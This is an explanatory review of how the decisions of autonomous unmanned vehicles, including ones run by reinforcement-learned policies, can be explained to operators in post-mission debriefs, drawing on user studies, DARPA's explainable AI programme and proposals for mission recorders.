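# Explaining the decisions of autonomous unmanned vehicles to operators in post-mission debriefs

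## Unmanned vehicles, learned policies and the debrief

An autonomous unmanned vehicle is a drone, ground robot, boat or submarine that carries no crew and chooses at least some of its own actions during a mission. A human operator is responsible for it. The operator assigns its missions, supervises or tests it, and decides afterwards what to use it for next. Aircrews and soldiers hold a debrief after a mission, which is a structured review of what happened and why. Operators of unmanned vehicles also need one, for example to decide whether to send a drone out again after it returns without the photographs it was sent to take.

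The debrief gets harder when the vehicle acts on a learned policy, a rule obtained by training that maps sensor readings to actions. No engineer wrote the rule, and the vehicle cannot explain its reasons as a human pilot can. Researchers therefore try to reconstruct the reasons from mission recordings and experiments on the policy. For policies trained by trial and error, this work is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on it. Few studies combine a learned policy, a real vehicle and working operators, so it helps to check which of the three each study had.

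### The layers of an autonomous vehicle

Most of these vehicles run several layers of software. A perception layer uses sensor readings to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. A planning layer uses that estimate to choose a goal, route or manoeuvre, and a control layer turns the choice into motor commands. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes an underwater version in which sonar and velocity sensors supply the perception layer, a planner uses the resulting picture of the surroundings, and a controller converts target positions into rates of surge, pitch and yaw. The layers interact constantly, so a sonar contact can trigger re-planning mid-leg, while an operator on the surface sees only that the vehicle changed course.

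Training can produce any of these layers. The most relevant method here is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed where the method had worked on real robots and graded each result on a scale from simulation only to commercial product. It rated walking in four-legged robots as mature, with several companies using learned controllers in machines they sell. Learned flight controllers for small drones had mostly flown indoors, in controlled spaces without obstacles, although one learned policy had raced drones at the level of human champions. In wheeled navigation (getting to a goal without hitting anything), most commercial systems still used hand-engineered software. Tang and colleagues attributed this to the learned systems' lack of safety,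 interpretability and generalisation. Where learned navigation worked outside simulation, it was usually one module in a larger hand-built system.

Military test flying has moved on since 2024. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight, with a human supervising. A month later, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that another modified F-16 had used infrared data to guide itself into intercept positions against a live aircraft. Mission planning, at the top of the stack, has changed less. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a US Navy test that September in which people planned the mission and an MQ-20 Avenger drone flew it autonomously. In research software, the learned part is often optional. For example, *The Unified Autonomy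 Stack* (2026), a common software base for flying and ground robots, offers a choice for navigation between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a form of predictive control, among its options.

A typical vehicle today combines conventional and learned control. A person or a conventional planner sets the goal, and a learned policy may handle some of the lower-level work. When such a vehicle turns back early, the cause may be a hand-written battery rule, a misread sensor or the learned policy. Anyone with access to the code can read the battery rule, but the learned policy is harder to explain.

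### What a policy learns

Saulières defines the standard terms. A state is the set of features that describe the situation at one moment. An action is something the vehicle can do in that state, and a reward is a number that scores the immediate result. The policy, written $\pi$, assigns an action to each state (or a probability to each possible action). The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the total reward the vehicle can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. The action-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy.

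Take an invented survey drone halfway to its target. Its state has three features: distance left, battery charge and headwind. It can continue or turn back. The designer has set a reward of 10 for coming home with photographs, 1 for coming home without them and −100 for a crash, and turning back is always safe. Suppose that in a light wind a drone that continues succeeds 95% of the time and crashes otherwise. Then continuing is worth

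$$Q(\text{light wind}, \text{continue}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 4.5$$

against 1 for turning back. In a strong wind success drops to 85%, and continuing is worth −6.5. A policy that picks the action with the higher value goes on in the light wind and turns back in the strong one. The switch comes at a success rate of about 92%, a threshold that appears nowhere in the design. It follows from the three rewards.

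The drone does not start with those percentages either. It has to estimate the values from training flights, and one common method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets how fast estimates change and $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose the estimate for continuing in a light wind is 4.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a training flight crashes, which gives a reward of −100. A crash has no next state, so the estimate becomes 4.5 + 0.1 × (−100 − 4.5) = −5.95. The policy stores only this new estimate, with no other record of the crash, and will now turn back in light winds until successful flights raise the estimate again.

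An engineer could look through a table of such numbers if there were only a handful of states. Vehicles that work from camera images or laser scans have far too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network, which computes its outputs from the sensor values through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training changes the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Each training flight slightly shifts many weights, and each weight affects decisions in many situations. An engineer can log every intermediate result of a decision and still find no entry that corresponds to "headwind too strong".

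Older AI programs, by contrast, drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and a printed trace of the inference steps could serve as the basis for an explanation. Learned models replaced these programs because they were expensive to build and failed easily in real conditions.

### The after-action review

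The best-known military debrief is the after-action review. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) describes it as a guided analysis of a unit's performance, in which the participants compare what was supposed to happen with what happened, judge the result and decide what to do differently. The guide warns leaders against letting it turn into a critique, where one person delivers a verdict and everyone else listens. The review can be a planned event with terrain models and video, or a squad leader and a squad going over a firefight using pinecones to represent the soldiers. The practice is still current, and a training circular that the U.S. Army announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) covers its use in combat as well as in training.

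All of this relies on people who can answer questions. If a squad stopped short of its objective, the facilitator can ask the squad leader why, follow up, and hear from the others who were there. The squad leader may misremember or make excuses, but the facilitator still has an account to examine. When a vehicle with a learned policy stops short, the facilitator has a track on a map and some telemetry (measurements of the vehicle's state that it sent or stored during the mission). The developers can describe how they trained the policy, but that does not establish why the vehicle stopped at that point on that day.

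Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe an ideal robot for an operator. After carrying out an exploration task, it would take part in the debriefing, give a summary, and answer its supervisor's questions about the alternatives it considered and where events departed from the plan.

### Johnson's Debrief

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presents Debrief, an explanation system for TacAir-Soar, a program that flew fighter aircraft in a battlefield simulation. In Johnson's example, the simulated pilot is on patrol and detects an unknown aircraft on radar. A surveillance aircraft confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects a line such as "I started using my weapons", and asks why the pilot did it.

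Debrief found the reasons for a decision by re-running it. During the mission, it stored the changes in the pilot program's working memory at each decision that developers had marked as worth explaining. To answer a question, it rebuilt the situation from these records, disconnected the program from the simulator, and ran the decision again to check that the program made the same choice. It then removed features of the situation one at a time, re-running the decision each time. If the program chose differently, the missing feature had been a reason. The weapons decision took seven of these re-runs, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it mattered. These facts included that the aircraft was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement had been satisfied. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different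 circumstances.

The 1994 system re-ran the pilot program's decisions to explain them, although a trace of the program's rules was available. Over 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, and Johnson argued that such traces contain too much about the implementation and too little about air combat. Re-running the decision filtered out the implementation details. The procedure needs a decision-maker that an engineer can run again but not necessarily read, so it is also relevant to neural networks. Counterfactual replay, the modern descendant of the idea, also depends on being able to run the decision-maker again.

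Two of Debrief's limits matter for unmanned vehicles. First, it needed the situation described as separate items that could be deleted, such as "known hostile", and its developers had to list those items in advance. A camera image contains no such items. Second, Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something, unless its developers had made "unknown" an explicit value. This is a significant gap because vehicles do turn back when something is missing, such as a radio link.

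US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried the system while it was still in development. They found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and for building confidence in it. They often wanted to challenge its statements, so Johnson added a type of question about beliefs. This is encouraging, though greater confidence is good only if the program deserved it. The pilots were experienced, but the aircraft was simulated and the policy was hand-written.

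### DARPA's autonomy challenge

In August 2016, DARPA made explaining learned policies a funded goal when it called for proposals for its explainable AI programme. The explanations were meant to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme had two challenge areas, one for intelligence analysts sifting images and other data, and one for autonomy. The reasoning behind the autonomy challenge is close to that of a debrief. Test pilots and operators will have to determine how and when to use a new autonomous system in future missions. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers specified, and unplanned opportunities arise. Past successes are a weak guide to such cases, so the operator needs to know what those successes depended on.

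DARPA wanted test problems built around reinforcement learning, and expected that explanations might also have to cover planning and control modules. It was most interested in the higher-level decisions that bear on the missions an operator manages, and less in motor control. But according to the survey by Tang and colleagues, reinforcement learning had matured furthest by 2024 in walking, which operators seldom have questions about. Much of the research on explaining learned mission decisions has therefore been ahead of what deployed vehicles can do, though the F-16 flights of 2026 suggest that the gap is closing.

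Gunning (2017), who managed the programme, explicitly tied the autonomy challenge to the military debrief in a programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. An operator directs autonomous systems through a series of simulated missions, the system "explains behavior in an after-action review", and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate. Gunning also listed questions a user would want to ask, including why the system did not do something else and when it fails. Six of the eleven development teams took on autonomy problems. One, led by the research company PARC, set out to explain the learned abilities of a drone in a flight simulator, and a team at Oregon State University used strategy games to develop tools for test pilots.

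By its end in 2021, the programme had produced a range of explanation methods, a public toolkit of code and papers, and many user studies. It had dropped its plan to test every team's system on common problems. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports 12,700 study participants, of whom 10,800 were unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Studies of this size can show how people in general respond to explanations, but they provide much less evidence about an operator who has to decide whether to trust a particular drone.

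### During or after, faithful or plausible

Operators also want explanations during a mission, when they must decide whether to intervene and may have only seconds to read. Sado and colleagues describe one established design for this, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which shows the operator the robot's current goal and plan, its reasoning and its projection of what comes next. After the mission, reviewers have time to go through the record and re-run a decision in many variants, and they use what they learn to make choices about future missions. But a reviewer who knows that the drone crashed may judge the earlier decision by that outcome.

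The term "post-hoc" can be confusing here because in the technical literature it refers to the policy's training, not the mission. An explanation is post-hoc if it is generated after training rather than read directly from a policy that is interpretable by design, such as a set of rules. A post-hoc method can therefore run during the mission, and a debrief can use a policy that is interpretable by design.

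A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision, while a merely plausible one sounds right to the listener but may not be true. Post-hoc methods can produce plausible explanations that aren't faithful because, as Sado and colleagues note, they can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. DARPA listed techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning among the approaches it might fund.

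Every useful explanation of a neural network's decision leaves things out, because a perfectly faithful account would include all of the network's arithmetic, which no operator can use. A simple, plausible story might be all an operator needs if it predicts the vehicle's behaviour well, but listeners are poor judges of which stories do that. In experiments by Hase and Bansal, cited by Sado and colleagues, people read explanations of a system and then predicted what it would do. The explanations they considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict.

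Suppose the survey drone turned back on a cold, windy morning because its policy responded to the low voltage of a cold battery. It would have turned back in still air too, but the operators in the debrief attribute the decision to the headwind, which they all find reasonable. Re-running the decision with the wind set to zero would expose the mistake. Without that check, the operator waits for a calm day and sends the drone out in the same cold, and it turns back again.

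## What operators need to learn from a debrief

The operator in the cold-battery example planned the next mission badly because the debrief had ended with the wrong explanation of the last one. It is therefore sensible to choose what a debrief covers by starting from the decisions that follow it. The operator has to decide whether to send the vehicle out again, what limits to put on it (such as a minimum temperature or a maximum distance), how closely to supervise it, and what to report for repair. Details that could not change any of these decisions can stay in the log.

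Operators can get these decisions wrong by trusting the vehicle too much or too little. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example of each for drone pilots who receive software alerts about radio jamming. A pilot who trusts the software too readily may abort the mission over a false alert, and one who distrusts it may ignore a real alert and lose the drone. After a debrief, the equivalent mistakes are sending out a vehicle that can't do the job and grounding one that can. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using the vehicle where it is competent and only there.

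*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) defines trust as the operator's willingness to rely on the vehicle when the outcome of the mission is at stake. In its example, a ground vehicle carries a valuable payload, and the operator shows trust or distrust by approving or rejecting the vehicle's plan.

### Five questions

An operator making these decisions has five main questions. What did the vehicle do? Why did it do that? Why didn't it do something else? What would it do if the situation were different? Will it do the same thing again?

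Operators need to know what the vehicle did, but a log of positions and depths does not list events such as "surveyed the area" or "went back to look at an object". *Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, by Hastie, Liu and colleagues, describes REGIME, a system that wrote post-mission reports for autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) on mine-hunting missions. It identified such events in the navigation log and matched them against the mission plan. Wang and Hastie had presented an earlier version in *A Prototype for AUV Post-mission Debrief Generation from Metadata*. On 215 real missions, REGIME recognised events with 79% accuracy, so about one event in five was missing, spurious or mislabelled.

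People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software that steers a vessel clear of collisions. The software scores each possible manoeuvre on seven costs, including collision risk and deviation from the planned course, and picks the one with the lowest total. Each explanation compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, such as turning the other way, and reports only the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre did better by the widest margin. Four experienced marine officers tried the explanations on simulated encounters. The explanations helped most in encounters with several vessels, but they could also increase the officers' workload. A learned policy does not usually produce an itemised score like this, so "why not the alternative?" is harder to answer.

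Anyone who has to approve the vehicle for new conditions needs to ask what it would do in hypothetical situations. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. Its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and learns that the sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B. A nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The software tests the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and reports that X is too close to a storage drum. Nobody had yet built this design, which depends on a decision-maker with written plans and explicit beliefs. The inspector would want to ask the same question about a learned policy, but would probably need to try many more cases, because no written rule covers the cases between those tested.

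The answer to "will it do the same thing again?" depends on the other answers. If the policy hasn't changed and always picks the same action in a given state, it will repeat its choice whenever its inputs are the same. The inputs are rarely identical, though, and a slightly higher battery voltage might change the decision. If the developers retrain the policy between missions, the conclusions of the last debrief may no longer hold.

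### Who is asking

People in different jobs need different information from a debrief. Hastie and colleagues showed mission videos to operators, managers, maintenance crew and environmental scientists, and asked them what a report should contain. Operations managers wanted all the information, in brief. Maintenance crew wanted to know only what had gone wrong and what would help in training staff. The scientists, who use the data AUVs collect, cared only whether the data were valid.

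After the mission, a commander would also want to check that the vehicle stayed within its authority to act. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) discusses an uncrewed ground vehicle under a commander's orders, and emphasises regular reporting, clear limits on what the vehicle may do by itself, and a rule of "trust but verify".

The table applies the five questions to five roles, with examples about the survey drone that turned back. One person may fill several of these roles in a small team. Hastie and colleagues did not study test pilots or accident investigators, so those rows are based on what the jobs involve.

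| Role | Decision after the mission | Questions that matter most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to send the vehicle again, and how closely to watch it | What did it do? Why? Will it do so again? | Will it turn back again tomorrow morning? |
| Mission commander | Which objectives to give it, and with how much authority | What did it do? What would it do if...? | Would it still turn back if the photographs were urgent? |
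| Test pilot | In which conditions other people may use it | Why not the alternative? What would it do if...? | At what battery voltage does it stop going on? |
| Maintainer | What to repair, replace or report to the developer | What did it do? Why? | Was the voltage really low, or did the sensor misread it? |
| Investigator | Whether it kept to the rules, and what has to change | Why? Why not the alternative? | Why did it fly home when there was a nearer place to land? |

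Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, offer a more systematic way to find out what operators need. They drew up 17 questions for teams designing missions with several drones. Four concern explanations: in which situations people would want one, why, what information it should include, and what might lead them to overrule the drone after reading it. The researchers think an explanation should include what the drone knew at the time, what it decided and the reason. An operator who disagrees with the reason can then watch the drone more closely, reduce what it may do without permission, or ask for changes such as retraining its image recognition. Operators have much the same choices after a debrief.

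A scenario that came from discussions with the US Navy shows why the debrief also needs to establish what the mission called for. Most drones fly home when the battery runs low. In this scenario, though, a drone that finds someone who has fallen overboard is meant to stay if no other rescuer is nearby, landing on the water to act as a beacon. Flying home, which would be routine on a survey, would be a serious failure here.

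The 17 questions are a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for them is limited. The researchers worked closely with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, but when they tested the list on a new firefighting scenario, they answered the questions themselves using notes from earlier brainstorming sessions. It is therefore unclear how well the list works in a live interview.

### How much explanation is useful

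In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations on the display of DroneResponse, a system in which one person supervises several small drones during a search. They first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a course on drone software. When several events happened at once, 83% could not understand or verify all of them.

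The researchers simplified the display and showed new recordings of about 90 seconds each to 78 crowd workers without drone expertise and seven people who flew or developed drones. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Of the crowd workers who saw brief explanations, 64% understood both events and what the drones did in response, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. Each crowd worker saw only one of the five recordings, an average of about 16 people per recording, so a few individuals may account for the gap.

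This result also may not carry over to a debrief, because the most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and a reviewer can pause a recording. The study probably supports giving the short account first and keeping the detail available, but it gives little reason to leave the detail out altogether.

A second result is more worrying for debriefs. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started tracking it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. Crowd workers who watched this recording got 23% of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a single drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made people's over-trust worse. Their design can't really show this, because every recording came with some explanation. But it does show that people, including experts,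 can miss that a clear explanation is wrong. One of their remedies, showing operators the image the drone acted on and letting them judge it, would suit a debrief well. The drones were simulated. Their image recognition was learned, but they used hand-written rules to switch between behaviours such as searching and tracking.

The best-known work with specialists is on underwater vehicles. MIRIAM is a chat interface, built on REGIME, that runs next to a map display and answers typed questions about an AUV during its mission. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives sample exchanges. In one, an operator sees the vehicle spiralling upwards and asks why. MIRIAM lists two possible reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle may be surfacing to get its position from GPS, or moving to a safe depth for transit. When the operator asks again after more data has arrived, MIRIAM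 gives one reason with high confidence. It can also answer "why not" questions, for example by replying that the vehicle may not surface for GPS on this leg of the mission.

MIRIAM's reasons come from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained why the vehicle was behaving as it was. The developers turned this account into a decision tree, and they suggest that the same method would work for vehicles that use deep learning. It could produce explanations for such a vehicle, but they would be the expert's interpretation. The method doesn't check them against the vehicle's policy, so they could be plausible without being faithful to it.

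Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) followed up in *Explainable Autonomy* by asking how many reasons such an interface should give and in how much detail. They divided 21 people who worked with AUV software, some of them operators, into three groups of seven. The groups watched the same three simulated missions with different explanations, which they rated on scales from 1 to 7.

| Style of explanation | Helped me understand the vehicle (of 7) | Worth reading (of 7) | Trust (of 100) |
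|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, briefly worded | 5.86 | 6.24 | 72 |
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.31 | 5.76 | 77 |
| One reason, in detail | 5.00 | 5.62 | 68 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored highest on understanding, the only measure with a statistically significant difference. In one mission, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. People who had seen a single reason may have felt that the system had changed its mind, whereas the other groups had already seen the alternative. However, the single-reason group's ratings for understanding how AUVs work rose with each mission and finished the highest of the three groups.

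The groups were small, and the ratings measure whether people felt they understood the vehicle, not whether they could predict it. The participants were also specialists who may not have needed the detail. Still, the advice seems sound for a debrief in which the evidence can't separate two causes. The reviewer should briefly name both and say what evidence would decide between them. The full log from a recovered vehicle will often rule out some of the causes that an operator had to consider during the mission.

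Even a brief explanation should include the cause. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed videos of a simulated inspection robot that failed to finish its task, and analysed 238 sets of responses from members of the public. Viewers guessed what had gone wrong, read an explanation, then guessed again. Some explanations only recounted events, such as that the robot set out, slowed down, stopped and could not continue. These made viewers more confident in their diagnosis but no more accurate. Explanations that gave the circumstances, for example that the robot had been working hard and was low on power, improved both confidence and accuracy. A debrief that replays the vehicle's track on a map without establishing a cause is much like the explanations that only recounted events, and could easily make operators more confident in a wrong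 diagnosis.

### How trust changes during a flight

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in a real aircraft. Between 2021 and 2023, the company Ribbit tested a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself while a pilot on board or on the ground stood ready to take over. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed data from more than 200 hours of these tests. Using cockpit video and flight measurements, they estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation had required. In the researchers' model, the pilot takes over when the situation requires more trust than the pilot has in the aircraft.

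Taxiing required little trust, but pilots sometimes took over anyway because the software drove more gently than they liked. Takeoff required more, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off lowered the pilot's trust, even if the dip was safe. Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the software held its path more precisely than the pilots did. Landing required the most trust. Pilots were also willing to make larger test motions when they flew the aircraft themselves, although they knew the software had finer control.

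An overall verdict on whether the crew trusts the aircraft would leave out most of this. A debrief that covers each flight phase separately can help the operator decide where to relax supervision and where to be ready to take over. It can also identify which interventions an explanation would prevent. If the review establishes that the dip after lift-off was harmless, the pilot has less reason to take over next time. Explaining the slow taxiing would do little to prevent an intervention, since the pilot just wants the aircraft to go faster.

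This study involved a real aircraft and the people who tested it, which is rare. However, it did not test any explanations, and the paper describes control laws that engineers tuned rather than a learned policy. The five participants rated their trust long after the flights, when they knew how each one had ended. Several of the researchers worked for Ribbit.

### Gaps in the evidence on needs

None of these studies asked working operators what they needed to know about a real vehicle with a learned policy. Most of the vehicles followed rules, which may well affect what people ask for. An operator who knows that a vehicle follows rules can be satisfied by hearing which one applied. With a learned policy there may be no such rule, and the operator may need to see how the decision changes across a range of conditions. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators want this information or how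 much of it they can use.

The participants are also a problem, because many were crowd workers, as in DARPA's programme. Specialists are scarce, and those who take part often have ties to the product. For example, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, tested MIRIAM on 16 people who all worked on the control software it plugs into. Such people know the vehicles well, but they already understand much of what a customer's operator would need explained. There is even less evidence for uncrewed surface vessels. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) notes that little is known about how people work with them in the field, including how operators form a mental model, a working idea of how the vehicle behaves.

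Many of the findings are also based on stated preferences, and Hase and Bansal's experiments are a reason not to rely on such preferences alone. Measuring understanding and reliance directly requires other tests.

### Air, ground and sea

How much information the debrief needs to provide also depends on what the operator saw during the mission. The table compares typical cases and gives rough times.

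| Vehicle | What the operator can see during the mission | Data that comes back live | Time until the next mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Often the drone itself, plus its video and position | Video and telemetry over Wi-Fi or a mobile network | Minutes, after a battery change |
| Ground robot | The view from its cameras, and seldom the robot itself at a hazardous site | Video and telemetry, with gaps behind thick walls | Minutes to hours, or much longer if it gets stuck where people can't go |
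| Surface vessel | Its position on a chart, plus camera or radar images | Telemetry by radio, and less video far from shore | Hours to days |
| Underwater vehicle | Usually only an estimated position | Short acoustic messages, with gaps | Hours to days, after recovery, download and recharging |

A DroneResponse operator gets near-live video from every drone and may be standing within sight of them. If a drone turns back, the operator may have a good idea why before it lands, and can often test that idea with another short flight. The main risk is that the team changes the battery and sends the drone out again without reviewing anything.

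Underwater vehicles are at the other extreme. They communicate by sound because radio hardly travels through water. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) reports MIRIAM's first trials with a real AUV, in a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle could run for 8 to 14 hours. Its acoustic modem had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second. At that rate, with no interruptions, an eight-hour mission would return about 50 megabytes, roughly a minute of phone video. Real links are slower and drop out. The trials exposed this problem in the software, because the simulator used to develop MIRIAM had treated the vehicles as permanently connected by Wi-Fi.

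With so little contact, nobody can steer an AUV closely, so it makes more decisions alone. Its operator sees fewer of them and has more to ask about afterwards. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a vehicle that breaks off a transit and surfaces to update its position from GPS. This is normal behaviour, but an inexperienced user may not know why it happened, and little or no information reaches the control centre to explain it. The resulting distrust can lead operators to interrupt missions that were going well. Explaining an unexpected ascent in the debrief could prevent unnecessary interruptions on later missions.

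Faults are hard to diagnose for the same reason. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) draws on experience of sea trials at a NATO research centre. In its example, an instrument's software restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sensor that measures speed over the seabed intermittently loses its signal. None of these would be serious alone, but together they can make navigation unreliable. The operator then has to work out which problem came first, which ones followed from it, and what to check before the next launch, under pressure to answer quickly because time at sea is expensive. This account is professional judgement, not the result of a study, but it matches the constraints measured in the loch trials.

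For an AUV, the debrief is often the operator's first chance to see most of what happened. The debrief can use only what the vehicle stored, because most of the sensor readings behind a decision were too large to send and a new flight or dive will not reproduce them exactly.

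## Recording the mission and choosing what to review

Before launch, someone has to choose what the vehicle will record, without knowing which of its decisions the operator will ask about. If a drone logs only its position, the operator can see that it turned back after eleven minutes, but not whether the cause was the wind, the battery or a bad sensor reading.

### What to store for each decision

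A good way to test a log is to have an engineer use it on the ground to put the policy back in the same situation and check that it chooses the same action. If it chooses a different one, the log is probably missing something that affected the decision. A log needs eight kinds of record to pass this test and to let engineers make sense of the result.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
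| The policy's inputs, exactly as it received them | Nobody can re-create the decision |
| The action the policy chose, and the action the vehicle carried out | Reviewers blame the policy for an action that a safety rule substituted |
| The scores of the alternatives, if the policy produces them | A close call looks the same as an obvious choice |
| The policy's internal memory | The same inputs can lead to a different action on the ground |
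| Versions and settings of the policy and the other software | Engineers test a policy that did not fly the mission |
| Random seeds | A policy that chooses partly by chance may choose differently next time |
| Operator commands, with the times they were sent and received | An order from the operator looks like the vehicle's own decision |
| Position and time from an independent source | Errors in the vehicle's navigation stay hidden |

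The inputs need the most care. Software usually shrinks and adjusts a camera image before passing it to the policy, and the log should contain the adjusted version. Suppose a drone makes one decision a second on a 22.5-minute mission, and its policy receives a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels each time. At one byte per pixel, the 1,350 images take up about 9.5 megabytes. The same number of uncompressed high-definition colour images would take up about 8.4 gigabytes. Compression would save space, but the common formats alter pixel values slightly, which could change a close decision. It therefore makes sense to keep the small images unaltered for re-running decisions. Reviewers also need ordinary compressed video to watch, because the small images may not show what was really in front of the drone.

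Internal memory is easy to overlook when deciding what to log. Designers often use recurrent networks, which carry numbers over from one decision to the next, when the vehicle can observe only part of its situation. If the log includes those numbers for every decision, an engineer can start a re-run anywhere in the mission. With only the inputs logged, the engineer has to start at launch and feed in every input in order, and one missing input could throw off every later decision.

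Some policies assign a probability to each action and then draw one at random. The log should therefore contain the random seed, which is the starting number from which software generates a sequence of chance values, or, more simply, the result of each draw.

The independent record matters because the policy receives only the vehicle's estimate of its position. If an underwater vehicle's estimate has drifted, it may survey the wrong strip of seabed while its log shows it on course. A GPS fix on surfacing, or tracking from a support ship, would reveal the error. Clocks also need to be checked. If the clocks on a drone and its ground station differ by two seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second will appear 30 metres from where it was when the operator sent a command.

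### Fixed intervals or events

A recorder can save data at fixed intervals or whenever a particular event occurs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder that does both. The suggested defaults are an entry every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors and every 10 seconds for camera images, with additional entries for events such as a user's command. These settings may be fine for a slow robot that talks to people, but on a drone that makes one decision a second, they would miss the sensor readings for half the decisions and the images for nine out of ten.

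Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* that sampling a drone's state once a second can miss the moment when it stops flying to a waypoint and starts to land, while 20 samples a second mostly repeat the same information. Their system, SRDrone, makes an entry only when the drone finishes an action, such as taking off or flying to a set of coordinates. Each entry contains the drone's position and heading, a tag if the action failed, and what the drone observed if the action was meant to look for something.

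This removes the repetition, but also anything that happened partway through an action. A drone that swerved during a long leg and then recovered would leave normal entries at the start and end of the leg. SRDrone also discards the images from failed attempts to detect an object, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback. If the drone turned too far and took its picture before it was steady, the system has discarded the blurred image that would explain the failure.

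A more general weakness of event logging is that failing to act does not trigger an entry. If a search drone flies over a person in the water without reacting, the log may contain nothing for the moment the operator most needs to examine.

For mission-level decisions, it is probably best to save a full record every time the policy runs, which captures decisions to carry on as well as decisions to change course. This would be harder for a policy that controls motors many times a second. Sensor data that arrives faster than the policy runs can go into a temporary buffer, which the recorder saves permanently only when something happens.

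The recorder also needs enough capacity for the whole mission, because such recorders overwrite their oldest data when full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds might be enough to explain a collision, but not a turnaround caused by a battery that had been draining too fast for ten minutes, or to review a 14-hour underwater mission.

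### What standards and regulators ask for

In 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* said that researchers still had to work out what a robot's black box should record, how often and over what period. Several groups have since proposed answers, but none specifically for learned policies on unmanned vehicles.

The 2022 black box draft is the most concrete. It specifies the format of each field, down to the number of characters, but for entries about the robot's operation it requires little more than time stamps and a checksum to detect corrupted data. Battery level, sensor readings, images and decisions are optional. The draft records a decision as a numerical code with an optional reason, such as a code for turning left followed by "obstacle detected". It has no dedicated field for the scores of the alternatives or the policy's memory, although manufacturers can define extra fields.

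In this design, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues also want the robot to be able to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note that this conflicts with the one-way flow because the robot would have to read its own recorder. A debrief avoids the conflict because people read the data after the mission.

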